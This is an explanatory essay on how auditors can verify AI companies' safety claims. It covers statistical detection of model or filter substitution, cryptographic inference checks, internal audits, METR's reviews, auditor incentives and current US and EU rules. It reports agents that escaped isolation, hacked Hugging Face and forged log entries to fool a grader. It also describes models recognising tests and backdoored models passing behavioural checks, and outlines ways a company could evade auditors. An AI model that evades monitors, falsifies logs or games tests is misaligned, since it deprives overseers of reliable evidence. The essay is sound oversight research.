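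Suppose the tested model and filter fail 1.4% of hazard tasks. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and a 5% chance of missing a real increase. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the tested failure rate, *p*<sub>2</sub> the served one and *m* their average, the usual approximation for the number of prompts to send to each system is

*n* = 1.645² × [√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

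The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rates. For Alder, this gives:

| What Alder serves | Overall failure rate | Prompts to each system |
|---|---|---|
| A much looser filter | 6% | about 360 |
| The looser filter for one request in ten | 1.86% | about 16,000 |
| A slightly looser filter | 1.6% | about 80,000 |

A large change is therefore easy to detect, but Alder can hide it by applying it to only some requests. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes much more than ten times as many prompts.

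The auditor can tell two models apart with fewer prompts by testing general knowledge instead of toxicity. In the experiments by Schnabl and colleagues, the rounded model in the TEE gave toxic answers 2.4% of the time, and the 16-bit model on the graphics chip gave them 2.6% of the time. If those were the true rates, telling the models apart by toxicity would take about 130,000 prompts per model. They scored 51.4% and 58.9% on MMLU, a gap the auditor could detect with about 950 questions. Ordinary knowledge questions also look less like a safety audit. But a difference in MMLU scores would only show that Alder had changed something, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the change affected safety.

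Regular monitoring requires a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who tests every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing the chance per test to 0.1% requires roughly twice as many prompts.

Some substitutions would go undetected however many prompts an auditor could practically send. A model with a backdoor can match the tested model on every prompt that doesn't contain a secret phrase. A filter that Alder has loosened only for questions about viruses will pass a test about nerve agents. And if Alder recognises the auditor's account, it can send the auditor's requests to the tested model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Auditors should therefore vary their prompts and use accounts and payment details that look like those of ordinary customers.

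### Spot-checking the calculation behind an answer

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to check a small part of the calculation that produced an answer. In a neural network, each number in a layer is a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, passed through a fixed function. If Alder runs a different model from the one tested, the numbers in its layers won't fit the tested model's weights.

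The check works like this:

1. Someone the verifier trusts computes a commitment to the weights of the tested model and publishes it.
2. For each request, Alder sends the answer and a commitment to all the intermediate numbers.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge. It selects one number in the last layer, then one of the numbers that fed into it, and so on back to the request.
4. Alder reveals the numbers on this path, everything that fed into them, and the weights involved.
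5. The verifier recalculates each number on the path and compares it with the one in Alder's commitment.

The verifier follows a whole path rather than checking single numbers at random, because similar models produce nearly the same numbers in their early layers. Many single checks would therefore pass even if the models' final answers were quite different.

The method is much faster than a full zero-knowledge proof. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the intermediate numbers took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. Verification took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

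Anchuri and colleagues tested whether a path would expose a different model by measuring how far that model's numbers were from the values that the tested model's weights required. They first compared two image networks, one trained to distinguish dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. Across 176,100 random paths on 3,522 pictures of dogs, the average gap along a path was never below 0.070. They then compared the base version of Llama-2-7B with its fine-tuned chat version. This resembles the case where Alder serves its model from before safety fine-tuning. The weights differed by only about 5%, but the average gap rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

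The check never missed a substitution in these experiments, and Anchuri and colleagues consider the chance of a miss negligible. But the evidence for language models is limited to 25 pieces of text and one pair of models. By the rule for clean samples, 25 successes give only 95% confidence that the method would miss fewer than about 11% of such texts, and other pairs of models might be harder to tell apart. The verifier must also allow for rounding differences, as in most re-runs of training.

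A cheater might instead run another model and invent intermediate numbers to fit the tested one. Anchuri and colleagues tried this for Llama-2-7B by starting from random numbers and adjusting them step by step. They checked about 3.5 million paths, and none came close to passing. In another experiment, they altered the tested model's output by swapping its most and least likely words, and the check detected every attempt.

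But they acknowledge that a cleverer cheater could change very few numbers. If a layer has 4,096 numbers and the cheater falsifies one, a single random path may have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of going through it. A 95% chance of detection would then take about 12,300 paths. Protecting language models against a cheater who can choose any output and invent any intermediate numbers remains an open problem. The method also can't detect a substitute whose answers barely differ from the tested model's, since the argument for it depends on the outputs being clearly different.

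If two competing companies run the same model, a customer can check an answer by sending the same request to both. If their answers differ, a search that repeatedly halves the calculation finds the first step where they disagree, and the customer needs to check only that step. Anchuri and colleagues show that the number of search rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size, but the method requires at least one of the companies to be honest.

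The biggest drawback for a company with a secret model is that every check reveals some of the model's weights. Alder might accept revealing them to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, but not to the public. The check also doesn't cover anything after the model's output, so if Alder keeps the tested weights and loosens the filter, as it did in April, every path will still pass. Comparing the answers to a few hundred hazard prompts could still expose the change, provided that the looser filter fails on about 6% of them and Alder doesn't recognise who is asking.

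## Auditors inside the company

An auditor has to read the company's records and talk to its staff to check clause (d), that the release board saw the hazard-test results before approving the release. Outside reviewers who work this way have found mistakes in a published safety report, but a company that plans its forgeries carefully would probably deceive them.

### Tracing one release

Suppose the auditor picks one of Alder's releases at random. The auditor should draw from the models that customers have been able to use, not from the approvals in Alder's files, because a release that skipped approval would be missing from the files. The draw lands on a model that Alder launched on Thursday 26 March. An outside evaluator supplied the hazard-test tasks. The auditor follows the release from the written policy to the decision:

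| Record | What it contains | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Release policy in force in March | A rule that the board must see the final hazard-test result before it votes | Alder's policy team |
| Launch ticket | "Approved", entered by the release engineer at 08:50 on 26 March | Administrators of the ticket system |
| Evaluator's email | The 1,000 tasks, sent to Alder at 09:00 on 25 March | Not Alder, because the evaluator has a copy |
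| Test log | The end of the run at 18:40 on 25 March, with 14 failures | Alder, until an outside witness signed the log that night |
| Board minutes | A meeting on 24 March that reviewed "the final failure rate of 1.4%" and approved the release | Whoever wrote them |
| File history of the minutes | Creation of the file by an assistant on 2 April | Alder's IT administrators |

The creation date is suspicious but weak evidence, since people often write up minutes days after a meeting. The failure rate is much harder to explain, because Alder didn't have the tasks on 24 March, so nobody could have known the result.

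The witness's signature shows that the test result existed by Wednesday night, and the evaluator's email shows that it could not have existed before Wednesday morning. The email therefore reveals a problem with the minutes, which include the result but are dated before Wednesday.

There are at least three possible explanations. The board may never have met, in which case the assistant invented the meeting. Or it may have met on 24 March and approved the release without the result, and the assistant added the number later. Clause (d) is false in both cases. The third explanation is that the board met on the evening of 25 March and the assistant mistyped the date, which would make clause (d) true. The auditor would therefore check who opened the results file and when. If no board member opened it until 3 April, the third explanation is possible only if somebody showed the members the result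 some other way, such as on a shared screen.

A more careful forger would have dated the minutes 25 March. The auditor would then have to rely on calendars, messages and file-access records, nearly all of which Alder controls. If Alder refuses to hand them over without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditing standards provide.

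### A published claim that failed

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk reports, came across a real discrepancy of this kind in spring 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to its risk report, none believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

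Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16, with one answer missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

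METR's other objections to the survey matter more than the one missing answer, which hardly changes the risk. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would have been compatible with a 40% chance. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

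METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests of the model. An attestation can be right even when the evidence attached to it is inadequate, so a reviewer needs to report separately on whether the conclusion is right and whether the attached evidence is adequate.

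METR learned of the missing answer because Anthropic disclosed it, not by reading the original responses and follow-up messages. It received only summaries of the follow-ups, and a deceptive company would not have disclosed the problem.

### Interviewing people separately

If an auditor asks Alder's five board members whether they followed the release policy, all five will say yes. It is better to ask each member separately when and how they first saw the failure rate, what it was, and who argued against the launch. People who have agreed on a false story may not have agreed on those details.

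Suppose one member remembers a video call on Wednesday evening and a rate of "about one and a half per cent". A second remembers the call and an argument about the nerve-agent tasks. A third was on a flight and voted by message the next morning. These accounts differ but are consistent, and the auditor can check them against the call record, the flight and the message. Five accounts in identical words would be more worrying, because honest memories usually differ a little.

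The auditor should also talk to people who had no vote, such as the release engineer, the head of testing and the assistant who typed the minutes. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing staff across several departments to learn how a company makes decisions in practice, rather than how its policy describes them. They also recommend protected channels for employees to report concerns. An assistant who made up a meeting on a manager's orders is unlikely to admit it in front of that manager.

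Anthropic's survey illustrates the risk of letting the employer ask the questions. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but couldn't rule it out from summaries.

### Repeating the tests

An auditor inside the company can also repeat some of the developer's tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reproduce a sample to confirm that the company ran the tests as described. They also think auditors should be free to choose their own measures. For Alder's hazard test, it makes sense to do this in two stages.

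The first is the re-run described earlier, which can expose altered grades. If the failure rate is again about 1.4%, the auditor tests the model on 300 new tasks of the same kind. Suppose the model fails 15 of them, or 5%. If its true failure rate on such tasks were 2%, it would fail 15 or more in only about one in 800 audits.

Alder would then have measured honestly, but its tasks would be easier for the model than the auditor's. Alder may have chosen easy tasks or trained on them, or the auditor's tasks may be unusually hard. Rewording Alder's tasks helps to distinguish these explanations. If the model then fails many more of them, it has probably learned to refuse particular sentences.

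The auditor can reuse the new tasks only by keeping them secret, so Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that stop the company from watching. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot from August 2026 in which, according to three Google DeepMind staff members, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that protects both sides' secrets inside sealed chips, though Brundage and colleagues note that the trial involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

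### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" could refer to three weeks of remote testing or to several years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could tell how much confidence a particular audit supports:

| Level | Access | Duration | Can detect | Can't detect | Estimated cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
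| AAL-1, limited | Remote access to several versions of a model, with the option to turn off filters; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
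| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and of computer use; interviews across departments | Months at least | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
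| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; serious misstatements | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring equipment or chips | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all the company's computers; several audit teams; short-notice inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

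Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The traced release belongs at AAL-2. One sample conclusion for that level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is close to clause (d). But AAL-2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The first two levels are meant to catch error and carelessness. An AAL-2 audit would have a good chance of exposing Alder if it had run its hazard test five times and reported the best run, or if its board had forgotten to meet. But if Alder's managers had forged the minutes, edited the access records and coached the board members, the auditor might well confirm that the release gate was followed.

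Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, provided that companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreeing on standard methods. That forecast has held only partly. As of early December 2026, no auditor appears to have published a completed AAL-2 audit. Several reviews have had some of the elements, such as internal data and staff interviews, but each covered a narrow set of questions. The forecast dates for the two higher levels haven't passed, but early 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-3, given how much companies still withheld from reviewers in the second half of 2026.

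### What outside reviewers saw

METR's reviews are among the most detailed published examples of outsiders working with a developer's private evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted risk report on two of its models, a draft of its internal review, and sample data from its alignment tests (tests of whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend). In the risk report, Anthropic argued that the models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work.

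METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of the assumptions METR expected its verdict to depend on. It interviewed key employees and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. The checklist answers remain private.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. Anthropic had removed technical details about training and research from the public version of the report. Since METR had both the full and public versions, it could tell readers that the removals were reasonable and that Anthropic had marked each one. This helps readers, who can't tell from a redacted sentence whether the company removed a trade secret or something embarrassing.

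METR's investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 was more difficult. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

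For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts found with a broader search, including some from the first set.

The investigators tested whether the larger collection was complete in the same way an auditor traces a release. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts had small gaps. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

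Agents had put false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts to fool a program that they believed would grade them. They had found a way to make one command appear in the record while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. An honest developer can therefore submit a false log in support of a safety attestation if the AI system under examination can write to that log.

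OpenAI withheld a good deal from the investigators. They could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, although they could request data and spoke to nine researchers. The seven questions agreed on beforehand did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which it could do here.

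The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The agents used about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's list prices, as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

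The most recent of these reviews had the deepest access but perhaps produced the least public evidence. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

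Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

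METR used its freedom to disagree. Anthropic's August risk report concluded that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

None of these reviews was designed to trace a release approval, so there is little public evidence on how well auditors could check a clause like (d) at a real AI company.

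### What companies have promised

An auditor can show that Alder broke its release policy only if the policy sets specific requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, most drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

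The policies did best on the part that matters for clause (d), defining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on it. But many policies leave room for exceptions. For example, OpenAI's safety advisory group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, so an auditor could not count such a decision as a breach.

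Promises of outside checking were weaker:

| Commitment | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | 25% or less |
| Outsiders repeat the company's capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | Limited |
| Outsiders verify safeguards against misuse | OpenAI and G42 25% | 10% or less |
| The company doesn't interfere with outside findings | None | All 12 scored 0% |

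Anthropic's 75% is for a roughly annual review of whether the company follows its procedures. The review explicitly excludes whether those procedures work, so it could cover clause (d) but would provide little evidence about whether the model is safe.

The zeros in the last row mean that no company promised to let outsiders write and publish their findings without suppression. In April 2026, Anthropic could still have vetoed METR's review of its February risk report, though it removed nothing. For the November reviews, METR says that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and that METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered. This is better for readers than a veto because they still get a review and can see that something is missing.

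Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct, and some of those policies may have changed since. METR's reviews show that a company can give outsiders more access than its policy promises. The company can also withdraw that access at any time, unless a law or contract prevents it.

### What behaviour can't show

Even an auditor who repeats every test sees only how the model behaves during tests. Seth and Sankarapu's objection that a model can hide a dangerous tendency therefore still applies, particularly to the claim that a model has no hidden objective.

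Probability makes the argument precise. After a clean set of tests, the odds that the model has a hidden objective are

*new odds* = *old odds* × *P*(clean tests if it has one) / *P*(clean tests if it has none)

Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion. If a model with a hidden objective would always behave perfectly under test, both probabilities are the same, the fraction is 1, and the suspicion stays at 10% even after a million clean tests. If such a model would instead reveal the objective in one test out of 100, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests, and a clean result would reduce the suspicion to about 0.5%.

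So the argument is decisive if models can hide perfectly, but much weaker if they hide clumsily. Models that recognise tests are a reason to worry. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Those tests had also missed some mild misbehaviour, which made METR think there might be more.

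Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model to the voluntary access that companies already give some evaluators before a release. They propose three kinds:

- *Linear probes* are simple classifiers that look for a pattern, such as one associated with deception, in the numbers a model computes as it works.
- *Activation patching* copies some of those numbers from one run of the model into another, to find out which of them cause a behaviour.
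- *Before-and-after comparisons* look for what a stage of training changed inside the model.

Internal evidence can reveal things that a model's answers don't. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which a probe detected a model's intention to refuse a harmful request. That signal dropped sharply partway through the model's reasoning, before it answered. They also cite a blind contest to uncover a hidden objective, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data, though having the data may explain part of the difference.

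However, Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own. Even the deception probes described earlier would raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe would flag at least 95 of them, but it would also flag about 1,000 honest answers (1%), so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. An auditor could treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, but not as a finding. A probe trained on known examples of deception may also miss kinds that nobody has thought of.

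An auditor can still check a narrower claim, such as "The board saw the hazard-test results before it voted." The evidence for that claim is the messages, file-access records and memories of a few people from a particular time. A forger can tamper with this evidence, but the auditor at least knows what to look for, whereas an auditor checking the claim "The model has no hidden objective" may be looking for something that leaves no trace in the model's behaviour.

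The auditor can also check what Alder told the board about the tests. If the board's papers presented 14 failures in 1,000 tasks as proof that the model had no hidden objective, clause (d) would still be true, but the board would have approved the release based on a claim the test could not support.

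## Who pays the auditor and what a false statement costs

An auditor who finds that Alder's board minutes are false still has to report it. If Alder chose the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it next year, the auditor has a reason to call the false minutes a clerical slip. A field experiment in India found that auditors in this position often reported what their clients wanted, and that they became much more truthful when someone else chose and paid them. None of the main American or European rules for AI developers requires someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

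### Why a paid auditor may go easy

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from Alder and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If Alder would drop the firm after an unfavourable report, an honest unfavourable report would cost the auditor $1 million in profit. A false favourable one may cost much less. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* reports that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000. If the auditor had a 10% chance of getting caught and faced a fine of that size, the expected fine would be $74,500.

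Losing its reputation could cost the auditor far more. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron's fraud came to light. But Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few are left.

The developer can also get a lenient audit without anybody lying. If five honest firms disagree about how hard the hazard tasks should be, Alder can ask each how it would run the test and hire the one with the easiest tasks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. Scholl writes that if one agency's staff thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor.

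Audit fees are only one source of pressure on auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that Arthur Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. AI assessors often come from AI companies, so they may still own shares they can't yet sell, or hope to work for a company they are assessing. Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the developer to grant access, which is why METR worried about discouraging future invitations.

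### The Gujarat experiment

The best controlled evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

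Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably making up readings instead of measuring.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

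- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- *Central payment.* A common fund, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- *Back-checks.* Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
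- *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

The old system's reports were badly wrong. For soot and dust, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit:

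| Share of soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though the gap in the table's second row shows that some auditors were still skewing their results.

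In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

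The dirtiest plants responded most because only they were likely to face serious consequences if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call both figures tentative. They can't say how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks, and those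 known for leniency would still win clients without random assignment.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also set their fees in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

### From 473 factories to six AI companies

Only six companies signed the White House accord, and few organisations could audit them. Parts of the Gujarat system would work in such a small market.

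*Central payment* should be the easiest part to copy. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which AI companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million each for the largest. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level would cost about $1 million or more, so even the smallest of those contributions would pay for several. An assessor could no longer lose its fee by upsetting one company, but if it upset all of them, they could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. A compulsory levy would prevent this.

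*Random assignment* is harder. A Gujarat auditor spent about a day at a plant on each visit, and a new auditor could take over easily. An AI auditor may need months to learn a company's systems, so changing firms every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A public body could choose one of the three or four qualified firms at random and appoint it to Alder for three years. Conflicts of interest might leave only one or two firms to choose from, but Alder still couldn't dismiss its auditor for an unwelcome report.

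A small market might have one advantage, since Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations. But they add that American experience shows that incentive isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

*Back-checks* would need a different design. If a regulator gave each of six annual audits a 20% chance of a back-check, it would have a 26% chance of checking none of them in a given year. It would do better to have a second team repeat a fifth of the work in every audit, for example by regrading 200 of Alder's 1,000 hazard-test answers. The second team would need the same access as the first, and Alder would have to keep an unchanged copy of the model for it to test.

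*Accuracy pay* may not transfer well to AI audits. In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineers measured the same chemicals at the same outlet, so the regulator could compare two numbers. If two AI auditors disagree about whether Alder's board really considered the results, no measurement will settle it. Paying them to agree could also discourage an auditor from reporting something the second team is likely to miss. Accuracy pay might still suit parts of the audit that produce countable results, such as regrading answers.

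Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator acted on those that showed violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once. AI developers face much milder consequences.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who makes the safety statements | Who checks them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An auditor that each company hires | None |
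| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The state attorney general, with no required audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | State authorities, with no required audit | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | From 2028, an auditor that the developer hires; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
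| EU code of practice and AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office, plus outside evaluators in some cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The external auditor in the September accord is meant to assess whether a company's safety controls operate as intended. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have since agreed to each hire one by 31 December. By the same date, each must form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so a company may hire its auditor before there is a standard to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

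The accord also doesn't define independence. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that it leaves open who is qualified to do the assessments and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. A company could meet the deadline by hiring the firm that designed its controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is also no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

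Infosecurity Magazine reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding, but the accord creates no legal requirements. A company that lied about its audit would not break any rule in the accord, though it could face a consumer-protection suit like the ones over Grok.

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties fall on developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical weapon. A large company in Alder's position would therefore have to describe how it handles the risk that its hazard test measures.

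According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption would probably protect Alder if a hidden bug in its grading script had produced the wrong failure rate. It wouldn't protect Alder if the company had invented its logs. If Alder had carelessly failed to compare the live filter with the tested one, it might have acted in good faith but would struggle to show that its statement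 was reasonable.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state requires an outside audit.

Illinois will require annual audits, starting in 2028, of a developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety and must explain every deviation from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send a copy to the state.

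The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If Alder's framework promised that the release board would see the hazard-test results, the auditor would have a legal basis for checking clause (d), though that check wouldn't establish whether the framework itself is any good.

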